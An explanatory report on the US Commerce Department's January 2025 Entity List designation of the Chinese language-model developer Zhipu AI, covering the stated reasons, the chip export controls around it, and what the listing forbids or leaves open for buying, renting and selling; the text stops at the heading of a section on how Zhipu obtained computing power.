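# Zhipu AI on the US Entity List: the January 2025 designation and what the company did afterwards

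## Zhipu, the Entity List and the chip controls already in force

Zhipu AI is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots and coding assistants. It grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its main product is the GLM (General Language Model) family. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put Zhipu on the Entity List, which bars anyone from sending listed foreign parties US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence that officials normally refuse. Zhipu has since released a series of models, and it began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year after the designation. The US government had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to every company in China, including Zhipu, since October 2022, so Zhipu's progress after the designation does not prove that the designation failed or that it helped.

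Zhipu has called itself Z.ai abroad since July 2025. Its shares first traded in Hong Kong under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology, and the company has been named Z.AI Co., Ltd. since July 2026.

### The company before 2025

Zhipu was founded on 11 June 2019, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. Its founders, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, came from Tsinghua, where Tang had built AMiner, a search engine for academic papers that Zhipu now owns. In May 2022 researchers from the group published the training method that gave GLM its name. The method removes random stretches of a text and trains the model to write them back in, piece by piece. By the end of 2024 the company had a flagship language model, GLM-4-Plus, along with a voice model, a video generator that made six-second clips and an assistant that could operate a smartphone from spoken instructions.

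Zhipu was large only by the standards of a small market. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its flotation, ranks it as China's largest independent developer of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, and the second largest of any kind. Zhitong Finance, a Chinese financial news service, reported from the prospectus that this revenue was 312.4 million yuan, or about $43 million. Zhipu's net loss that year was about $408 million, so it depended on investors' money.

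In 2023 Zhipu raised 2.5 billion yuan (about $350 million) from investors that included the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group and Xiaomi, and the venture firm HongShan. In May 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million round that valued Zhipu at roughly $3 billion. State-backed funds from Beijing also hold shares, though DIGITIMES does not give dates for their investments. None of these backers controls the company. When it went public, Tang and the chairman, Liu Debing, together with their allies, held about 37% of the votes.

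### What a developer needs chips for

Compute is the amount of arithmetic a developer's chips can perform. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is their leading designer. Large computing jobs are usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

A developer uses compute for training and inference. In training, chips process trillions of words of text and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it will write. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Parameters are also called weights, and a developer releases a model with open weights by publishing them so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. Zhipu does this with much of the GLM family, so other people supply the compute for some of the inference.

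Many recent models, including later GLM models, are "mixtures of experts". They contain many blocks but use only a few of them for each token (a small piece of text, often part of a word). The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Their number, which may be a small fraction of the total, determines the compute needed per token.

A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token of training text, and inference at two per active parameter for each token that the model reads or writes. Take an invented model with 30 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text:

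- Training: 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Inference: 2 × (30 × 10⁹) = 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

A coding assistant can use a million tokens in one long session, and 60 million such sessions take as much compute as the training run. A million customers with one session a day would reach that point in two months. The rule is crude because it leaves out failed experiments and costs that grow with the length of the text, but it is good enough to show why a frontier developer has to keep buying chips after it trains a model. It has to serve the current model, which brings in the revenue, while it trains the next one, and both jobs often need the same machines.

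Training and inference place different demands on chips. Training spreads a single job over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between chips can matter as much as the speed of each chip. Inference breaks up into many smaller jobs, and the chip often waits for parameters to arrive from memory. A chip with modest computing speed and fast memory can therefore be a poor choice for training but a decent one for inference, which matters a good deal for what Nvidia could sell in China.

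### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Entity List is a supplement to those regulations and had a narrow purpose when it first appeared in February 1997. *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), published by BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, described the listed parties as foreign buyers involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them. Publication of the list notified exporters that a sale to one of these buyers might present a problem and would need a licence.

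The grounds have widened considerably since. BIS can now designate a party for activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, and a company can meet that test without any involvement in missile work. The list grew accordingly, from about 200 companies in its first decade to about 700 names by early 2017 and almost 1,400 by late 2020. The best-known addition is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and chips, which BIS designated in May 2019. By July 2024, six months before Zhipu's designation, the list included roughly 715 Chinese entities.

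Each entry sets out which items need a licence and how BIS will judge an application. BIS's guide, *Entity List*, gives the example of an item classed as EAR99, the residual category for goods with no specific control. An exporter can often ship such an item to a given country without a licence, but needs one if the buyer's entry covers "all items subject to the EAR". These requirements add to any that already apply to the country. If two policies apply to one sale and either requires denial, BIS denies the application. The exporter also cannot use the standing exceptions that excuse other sales from licensing unless the entry allows it.

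Many entries carry a "presumption of denial", which means that BIS refuses license applications unless there is a strong reason to approve them. In October 2023 BIS clarified, in the context of its chip rules, that it can still approve applications case by case under this presumption.

### A named buyer and a whole country

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) distinguishes the first Trump administration's "actor-based" approach, which worked mostly through the Entity List, from the technology-based and country-based controls that the Biden administration strengthened. An Entity List entry restricts sales to a named company and, if the entry is broad, covers even ordinary items. Country-based controls cover only goods above some technical threshold, but they apply to every buyer in the country, including firms that BIS has never heard of.

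The two kinds of control also have different weaknesses. Controls on named buyers can miss companies that are not on the list. In November 2020 Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, reportedly with some of its research teams and design skills. BIS did not put Honor on the list, and Honor went back to licensing technology from American firms. The Congressional Research Service also describes unlisted Chinese companies that allegedly passed controlled equipment to a listed one. Country-wide controls cover new and renamed Chinese companies too, but a chip designer can build a product that falls just below the threshold.

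### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued rules that required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its strongest products for training. They also restricted the sale of chip-making equipment, with a presumption that licences would be denied for Chinese-owned factories making more advanced chips. The rules limited both what Chinese developers could import and what Chinese chip makers could offer them instead.

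Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company got under the threshold by slowing the link between chips, from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second on the A800. The slower link is a real handicap in training, but evidently a tolerable one, since DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used the H800 for the language model that made it famous.

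According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS also concluded that the original rules still let China have chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones. On 17 October 2023 BIS changed the test to consider a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its performance per unit of area, so chips with slower links no longer escaped the controls. The controls covered the A800 and H800 by November. The update also imposed licence requirements worldwide for certain uses on behalf of companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, which made it harder to order chips through a foreign subsidiary.

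Nvidia revised its designs and announced the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 is an H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which makes it much better suited to inference than to training. BIS did not control it until the spring of 2025, so in January a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List could still buy it without a licence.

| Nvidia chip | Intended market | Rule for a Chinese buyer in January 2025 |
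|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Worldwide | Licence required since October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | China | Licence required since November 2023 |
| H20, L20, L2 | China | No licence required |

In December 2024, the month before Zhipu's designation, BIS also restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. This is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Some experts regard it as the main bottleneck for Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend series, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the restriction affected China's alternatives to Nvidia's chips too.

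None of this means that Chinese developers had no good chips. Whatever they bought before each rule took effect, they could keep, and BIS's slow and well-signalled rule-making gave them time to stock up. China's competition authority may have helped: in 2020 it had made Nvidia agree, as a condition of a merger, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs. There was smuggling too. At the time of the 2023 update CSIS put the number of restricted chips already in China at about 40,000 to 50,000, a figure that can only be a rough guess given the nature of the trade. And a developer could rent. The chip rules governed exports of hardware, and the Congressional Research Service still counted third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain open to China in September 2025. (A rule of January 2025 would have narrowed that route, but the next administration rescinded it.)

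For new purchases, though, country-wide export controls already covered the most important chips before BIS listed Zhipu. The company could not buy an H100 without a licence, and for more than a year it had not been able to buy the H800, the chip DeepSeek used. The designation added restrictions on the H20 and less powerful chips, which other Chinese companies could keep buying for a few more months, and on the many ordinary American products and software that no country-wide rule covered.

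## The January 2025 rule and the reasons given for it

BIS announced Zhipu's designation on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule appeared the next day in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025, 90 FR 4617), and took effect immediately.

BIS added eleven Chinese companies to the Entity List with this rule. Ten are the Zhipu parent company (Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology) and nine related firms with addresses in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The parent's entry lists the aliases "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology". The eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, works on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

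For all eleven entities, an exporter needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The entry for Zhipu's parent company does not carry "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made products, although Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter article on the designation, reported that Zhipu had received that status. BIS did attach the footnote to the companies of Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, in a separate rule of the same day, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). The two rules are next to each other in the Federal Register, which may explain the error.

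Items already aboard a carrier on 16 January, under an actual order, could travel on without a licence until 18 February, but anything not yet shipped needed a licence from the first day. Zhipu therefore had no chance to stock up after the announcement, whereas Chinese buyers had been able to do so before the country-wide chip controls took effect. BIS could move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual US requirements for notice, public comment and a delayed start.

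### The committee and its test

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins "where appropriate".

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is involved in them now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. In American criminal law, a police officer must have "specific and articulable facts" to stop and frisk someone. That requires more than a hunch, but less than an arrest and far less than a conviction. The committee's standard is similarly low. Even a company with a clean record can meet it if the committee sees a significant risk of future involvement. The committee must have facts that it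 could state, but the test does not require BIS to publish them.

The committee can add a company by majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. Three of the four departments can therefore designate a company over the fourth's objection, and any one of the four can then keep it on the list. BIS does not explain the difference. The government probably considers a mistaken designation less harmful than a mistaken removal, because American exporters would lose some sales and the foreign company would have some trouble, whereas a mistaken removal could help a foreign military. Unanimity also prevents the other departments from overruling the one whose information led to the designation. Commerce could not lift Zhipu's designation without the Pentagon's agreement unless the president ordered it.

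In the same rule, BIS removed Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center from an entry on India's nuclear establishment. Its reasons were largely diplomatic: easier cooperation on energy, more secure supplies of critical minerals, and a commitment by the leaders of both countries. BIS acknowledged in the same passage that India has openly tested nuclear weapons. An organisation can therefore be removed from the list because relations between two governments have changed, whether or not it has changed its own work.

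### The stated reason

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the ten Zhipu companies advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research" and that this was contrary to US interests. BIS gave the same reason for all ten companies without describing what any of them does, and it named no customer, contract, military unit, product or date. Its press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), has the same wording and no further detail.

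BIS gave more detail about the other companies it designated that day, though it published no evidence against them either. It accused Keyi Hongyuan of helping to develop lithography for Chinese factories that would make advanced chips for military use. It accused the Sophgo companies of contributing to chips for weapons and surveillance, supplying Chinese public security agencies, and posing a risk of diversion to Huawei. An outsider could start to check some of these claims, for example by looking for a sale to a police bureau, but would find it much harder to know where to start with the "development and integration" cited for Zhipu.

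The stated reason could mean that Zhipu works with the Chinese military or knowingly supplies it. It could also mean, more broadly, that any strong Chinese model developer advances military modernisation because the armed forces can use its research. The broader claim is easier to defend from public facts, since an army laboratory can download Zhipu's open-weight models like anyone else. But the same is true of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and BIS designated neither company in this rule, so the broader reading would not explain why BIS picked Zhipu.

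### The public evidence

There is little public evidence for the narrow reading. Zhipu's ties to the civilian state are publicly known. It began at Tsinghua, and its shareholders include state-backed funds from Beijing. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), an analysis from a regulatory news service, presented the designation as a sign that these ties can hurt the company as well as help it. The ties may explain why Zhipu attracted attention in Washington, but they are weak evidence of military work, since a city government's investment fund is not an arm of the military.

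Researchers can look for direct evidence of sales to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in its contract notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, drew on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 different organisations. A contract award to a Zhipu company would be good evidence that the PLA had bought from it, but BIS cited none when it announced the designation.

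The evidence of military use is clearer for other developers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) used procurement documents to show that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek's technology. But a military unit or its contractor can run an open-weight model without the developer's help or knowledge, so a document that mentioned GLM would support only the broad reading, by showing that the military found Zhipu's work useful. Supporting the narrow reading would take evidence of a contract or a joint project.

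BIS may well have stronger evidence that it has not published. Governments often keep intelligence secret to protect how they got it, so the lack of published evidence does not show that the accusation is false. But outsiders have to take the accusation largely on trust. Zhipu also has little chance of forcing BIS to disclose its evidence, because the 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions and leaves a company mainly with constitutional claims.

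Courts have reviewed official claims of military ties in cases over a separate Pentagon blacklist, with mixed results. In January 2021, the Pentagon labelled the phone maker Xiaomi a "Communist Chinese military company". A federal court threw out the label that year because the government's record did not adequately show that the PLA owned, controlled or was affiliated with Xiaomi. Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues (2025), a group of Republican committee chairmen in Congress, recounted the case in a letter urging the Pentagon to blacklist Xiaomi again on newer evidence. They also noted that the drone maker DJI lost its own challenge in September 2025. There is no sign that a judge has reviewed the claim about Zhipu.

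### The replies from Zhipu and Beijing

Zhipu responded in a statement on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, dated 15 January, which Geopolitechs reproduced in full. The company strongly opposed the decision and said it had no factual basis. It then described its origins at Tsinghua, its models since 2022 and the tens of millions of people who had used its chatbot. It did not mention the military or say whether it had ever worked for the armed forces or the police.

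Zhipu also predicted that the designation would not materially affect its business, saying it had all the core technology for large models. This argument covers software and know-how but not chips, which Zhipu does not make. Bloomberg (2025) noted that country-wide chip controls were already holding Zhipu back, which gives the prediction some support, but for a different reason from the one Zhipu gave. Zhipu had also raised about $410 million the month before, so it had reason to reassure investors whatever it privately expected.

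The Chinese government usually responds to American blacklists by calling them discriminatory. It did so in June 2026, when the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and others to its list of companies that it believes aid the Chinese military. The foreign ministry objected that the Pentagon had "unreasonably suppressed" Chinese companies and promised "necessary measures" to protect them, according to *BYD, Baidu, Alibaba, other tech giants are aiding China's military*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. That response concerned a different list and doesn't help establish the facts about Zhipu.

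There is no public sign that Zhipu has asked the End-User Review Committee to remove it from the Entity List, though a company can apply without announcing it. The designation was still in place on 29 April 2026, when *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, an entry in a database of official blacklists, showed the company on the US government's screening list and on a Taiwanese list for strategic high-tech goods.

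### Earlier designations of Chinese AI companies

Strictly speaking, Zhipu was not the first Chinese AI "unicorn" (a private start-up worth more than a billion dollars) on the Entity List, although the news magazine The Wire China called it that and several accounts presented its designation as a first. In October 2019 BIS designated SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, three facial-recognition companies that were unicorns at the time, along with the speech-recognition company iFlytek. BIS cited human rights, accusing the companies of playing a part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, a region in western China where the authorities used high-technology surveillance.

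BIS had designated an AI-related company on military grounds before Zhipu. In May 2020 it announced the designation of CloudMinds, a robotics company, for what it called "the procurement of commodities and technologies for military end-use in China", as Moolenaar and colleagues note in their letter.

Geopolitechs claimed more narrowly that Zhipu was the first Chinese large language model (LLM) company on the list. This is mostly right, depending on what counts as an LLM company. SenseTime, iFlytek and Huawei had all released LLMs by January 2025 and were already on the list, but BIS had designated them in 2019 for other reasons, before LLMs were a significant product for any of them. Zhipu was the first Chinese company on the list whose main business was LLMs. None of its direct rivals was listed. OODA Loop's *US targets China's answer to OpenAI with trade blacklisting*, which relays a Financial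 Times report, described Zhipu as "singled out among China's leading LLM start-ups".

The listing was awkward for international work on AI safety. Eight months earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu had joined 15 other AI companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about developing advanced models safely. According to Geopolitechs, it was the first Chinese company to sign them publicly. The commitments concern safety, so they are not evidence of whether Zhipu worked for the PLA.

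BIS's reasoning was also new in one respect. In 2019 it had objected to the use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang, and in CloudMinds' case to buying goods for the military. With Zhipu it objected to AI research and development, without naming a particular use or purchase. This difference matters if the Entity List is meant to change what companies do, and Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, described the list in the BIS press release as a tool to "shape behavior". A company accused of selling to a police force can stop those sales, but Zhipu would have to work out for itself what to stop doing, and if that meant advanced AI research, it would have to give up its business.

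## What the designation forbids and what it leaves open

The Federal Register rule requires a licence to export items subject to the EAR, reexport them from one foreign country to another or transfer them within a country whenever a designated company is a party to the transaction. The buyer, any intermediary, the recipient and the end user count as parties, but the seller does not. Items subject to the EAR include American goods wherever they are and some foreign-made products that depend on American technology or software. Nvidia's AI chips are subject to the EAR even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them.

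The designation therefore clearly covers chips delivered to Zhipu. Its effect is much less clear when Zhipu uses chips that stay in someone else's building, which matters because Zhipu rents computing power.

### Buying chips and servers

Without a licence, Zhipu cannot buy AI chips, or even ordinary servers and network equipment, from an American manufacturer. Because the parent company's entry lacks footnote 4, a foreign supplier may still sell Zhipu some products that involve American technology only in their manufacture. Advanced AI chips are still restricted under separate country-wide rules.

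Buying from a reseller inside China requires the same licence because the sale is an in-country transfer. This applies even if the reseller imported the chip legally and no American takes part. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) also forbids anyone to buy, use, store or finance an item subject to the EAR when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Both Zhipu and the reseller could therefore be breaking the rules.

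The law restricts sales through a Chinese reseller about as firmly as direct sales, but the restriction is harder to enforce. BIS has little power over a reseller that does no business with the US, and can usually do no more than add it to the Entity List too. A determined buyer therefore has a better chance of buying through a reseller than directly.

Zhipu could keep the servers it already owned on 16 January 2025, but its suppliers would need licences to provide American spare parts for those machines or to let Zhipu download proprietary American software for them.

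### The H200 policy and a worked example

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and is much more powerful than the H20. BIS put the policy into force on 15 January 2026, almost exactly a year after it designated Zhipu.

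BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must meet a long list of conditions. Among other things, it must show that:

- the sale will not delay orders from American customers;
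- the processing performance it has shipped to China in that product is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the US;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment;
- the recipient screens the people who use the chips remotely.

The policy does not cover designated buyers. The exporter must certify that no party subject to section 744.11 of the EAR takes part in the transaction, and all ten Zhipu entries cite that section. Without that certification, the application is still reviewed under the presumption of denial.

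The certification also bars remote access for designated companies, so a Chinese cloud company that buys H200s under the policy cannot rent them to Zhipu or give it remote access to an algorithm that someone else trained on the chips. The H200 policy is stricter on this point than the designation, which does not expressly ban renting.

The table compares Zhipu's position with that of a Chinese developer not on the Entity List, using the example of a server with eight Nvidia AI chips. The January 2025 rows show the position after Zhipu's designation took effect.

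| Server and date | Undesignated Chinese developer | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H20s, January 2025 | No licence needed | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Eight H200s, January 2025 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Eight H200s shipped from the US, January 2026 | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
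| Eight H200s from a reseller in China, January 2026 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

*U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, points out that the easier review applies only to exports from the US. Reexports and transfers inside China stay under the presumption of denial for everyone, which explains the last row.

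In January 2025 the designation cost Zhipu the H20, and a year later it cost Zhipu the chance of an H200 licence. The looser the rules for China as a whole, the more the designation matters. (The H20 is also below the two limits of 2026, but Nvidia designed it for China, so it would seem to fail the condition that ties Chinese sales to American ones.)

The H200 licensing policy helps Zhipu's rivals only if they receive the chips. When BIS announced the policy, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, but that figure is a poor guide to volume because one application can cover thousands of chips. If the Chinese government kept its companies from buying H200s, Zhipu lost little ground by being shut out. But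 any H200s that did reach its rivals under the policy gave them an advantage that Zhipu could not lawfully have.

### Renting chips from a Chinese cloud company

A customer who rents computing power sends in data and gets results back, while the chips stay with their owner. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein. On that reading, nobody exports or transfers anything to Zhipu when it rents computing power, so the designation does not forbid the rental.

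The opposing argument is that the EAR count the end user as a party. Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a thousand servers for a cluster that only Zhipu will use. The cloud company is the formal buyer, but a supplier who knew of the arrangement would have trouble claiming that Zhipu was not the end user. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose data centre where Zhipu is one of several hundred customers.

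The legal risk of renting chips also depends on how and when the cloud company acquired them. If it smuggled them in, GP10 forbids anyone who knows this from using them. If it bought H200s under the 2026 policy, it has undertaken not to let Zhipu use them. The safest chips to rent were those the cloud company had bought before BIS restricted them.

### Renting chips in a foreign data centre

For most of the period since the designation, Chinese companies could also rent advanced American chips in third countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia did much of this business. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), another law firm's summary, contrasts this access with the existing controls, which restricted direct exports to the same companies.

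Renting to Zhipu did carry some risk for cloud providers. In May 2025 BIS issued a policy on customers from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, the policy put cloud providers on notice that such customers might be training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, so BIS could treat a provider as having known of a violation. A provider would have found it hard to claim it had no warning about Zhipu, because BIS had publicly accused the company of advancing China's military modernization. But "military modernization" is broader than the uses named in the policy, so the notice did not amount to a ban on renting to Zhipu.

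BIS changed the rules on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. BIS reviews applications case by case. A data centre that was already providing that volume has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue.

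The rule also covers renting through an intermediary. It can apply to chips already in place if a data centre starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement still applies when someone else rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

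The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export-control lawyers, converts this to 758 H100s or H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value that it processes. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the threshold works out as follows:

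- Peak speed: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second.
- Speed at an assumed 40% of peak: 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- Time for a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of the earlier invented example with 30 billion active parameters: 1.2 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 139 days.

A Chinese developer can still train a mid-sized model abroad, slowly, on a cluster just below the threshold, but it could not use that cluster to train a much larger model in a reasonable time or to serve millions of users. Spreading the work over several sites may not help, since the rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads.

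The threshold depends on where a company is headquartered, not on whether BIS has designated it, so it is the same for Zhipu and DeepSeek. The designation could still matter when BIS reviews an application. If BIS regards the tenant as an end user of the chips, the Entity List's presumption of denial applies to Zhipu on top of the new rule. Otherwise, Zhipu gets the same case-by-case review as everyone else. The rule's general terms do not settle whether the tenant is an end user, though BIS is unlikely to be generous to a company it has accused of helping China's armed forces.

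The rule covers data centres "wherever located", which on its face includes those in China, but it does not cover those in the US, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Under this particular rule, a Chinese company can rent chips more freely in Virginia than in Malaysia, though an American cloud company may well turn Zhipu away anyway.

Lawyers and BIS also disagree about whether such rentals were restricted earlier. BIS maintains that it has restricted them since October 2023, when it required a licence for chips that were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, at least where that entity was the data centre's main user. The National Law Review article mocks this as a retroactive ban, and Wiley Rein says US export controls did not bar remote access before November 2026. The lawyers seem to have the stronger case, because BIS had published the opposite opinion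 twice and the 2023 wording did not mention renting. If BIS is right, though, some of the foreign suppliers that served Chinese developers over those three years broke the law without knowing it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to control remote access, and sent it to the Senate. BIS's November rule works less directly, by attaching the licence requirement to the chips that a data centre receives or uses.

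### Software

The designation does not cover published open-source software. The licence requirement in Zhipu's entry applies only to items "subject to the EAR", and the EAR exclude most software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely. Zhipu can therefore go on using PyTorch, the American-made toolkit most developers use to build their models, and the many free programs for running them. This exemption matters a great deal to an AI developer because so much of the field's basic software is open.

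A US company needs a licence to let Zhipu download proprietary American software, because the download counts as an export. Wiley Rein explains that BIS has long held that a foreign user can run software on an American server without an export taking place, provided the user cannot download it and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. An American vendor could therefore lawfully sell Zhipu access to an online design tool without a licence, but not a copy of it.

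It is hard to say legally whether free software counts as published if its terms limit redistribution. Some of Nvidia's CUDA software, which developers need to program its chips, has such terms. In practice, Zhipu would have little trouble getting a copy in China.

### Chinese chips and the Ascend guidance

Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, since the designation does not forbid Zhipu to deal with Huawei or any other Chinese supplier. A purely Chinese product would also be outside the EAR, but BIS does not consider advanced Chinese AI chips purely Chinese.

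BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued on 13 May 2025, sets out the reasoning. The chips are likely to be subject to the EAR because Chinese designers probably use American software and Chinese factories probably use equipment that depends on American technology. BIS therefore thinks it very likely that the designer needed a licence to send its design files to the factory, and that the factory needed another to send back the finished chips. If they did not obtain those licences, a violation has already occurred, and under GP10 anyone who knowingly buys or uses the chips commits another, with penalties that can include prison.

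BIS named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips it presumes are covered. The list is illustrative, and the guidance applies to any Chinese chip above the performance threshold in the US rules. A buyer can ask the supplier to confirm that it had the necessary licences, but this is unlikely to reassure a Huawei customer. BIS promised not to pursue people who obtain a chip only to test it or take it apart.

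The guidance applies to everyone, whether or not BIS has designated them. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* interprets it as a presumption that binds both Americans and foreigners. Formally, DeepSeek runs the same risk with an Ascend chip as Zhipu does. BIS's reasoning also has a consequence specific to Zhipu that the guidance does not mention. If an Ascend chip is subject to the EAR, selling it to Zhipu requires a licence because Zhipu is a designated company, even if Huawei made the chip lawfully.

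None of this is likely to stop a Chinese developer from buying Huawei's chips in China. The guidance interprets existing rules and rests on what BIS thinks is probable. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) describes it as notice that violations are likely, which is weaker than a finding about any particular chip. BIS would also need evidence from inside Chinese factories to prove a case. Companies with US business to lose have the most to fear, and a designated company has less of that business than most. The guidance may therefore worry Zhipu less than it worries rivals that are not on the Entity List.

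### Selling models and taking investment

The Entity List restricts the commodities, software and technology that go to Zhipu, but does not stop Zhipu from selling. It does not prevent an American company from paying to use a GLM model, because the company sends Zhipu only money. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the Treasury Department's separate list of "specially designated nationals" and generally may not deal with them at all, but Zhipu's Entity List designation imposes neither restriction.

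The same reasoning applies to US companies that host GLM. They download the open weights, run them on their own chips and sell the output to their own customers, without sending anything to Zhipu. A host would need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished code, such as an improvement that made the model run faster on Nvidia's chips.

An American programmer who uses a Zhipu coding assistant may send it large parts of a private program. Private source code written in the US is generally subject to the EAR, so sending it to a designated company's server may be an export to that company, even though the programmer thinks of the transaction as a purchase. Using a US host avoids this problem because the code stays with the host.

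The Entity List restricts exports, so it does not cover investment or payment. An American fund that buys Zhipu's shares exports nothing, though the Treasury separately restricts some investments in Chinese AI. The designation also does not extend to Zhipu's shareholders, so Alibaba and Tencent did not come under its restrictions by owning part of Zhipu.

### The Zhipu companies that BIS did not name

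BIS did not name any Zhipu subsidiary outside mainland China, and the entries do not include companies that Zhipu has set up since. The designation does cover branches and other offices that are not legally separate from a named company, as Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains.

In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that would extend designations to foreign companies at least half owned by designated ones. BIS suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. So as of December 2026 the rule does not apply to Zhipu subsidiaries that the Entity List doesn't name, even wholly owned ones.

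A subsidiary not named on the Entity List can for now buy an ordinary American server for its own use without the licence its parent would need, unless a country-wide rule applies, but it cannot lawfully buy the server for its parent. BIS has warned that a company acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell company" for a designated one is likely to violate the controls, according to the *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ* from Kharon, a compliance-data firm. BIS also encourages exporters who know that a buyer belongs to a designated company to check where the goods will end up, and a cautious American supplier may decide the sale is not worth the trouble.

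## How Zhipu has obtained computing power, and the shortage of 2026

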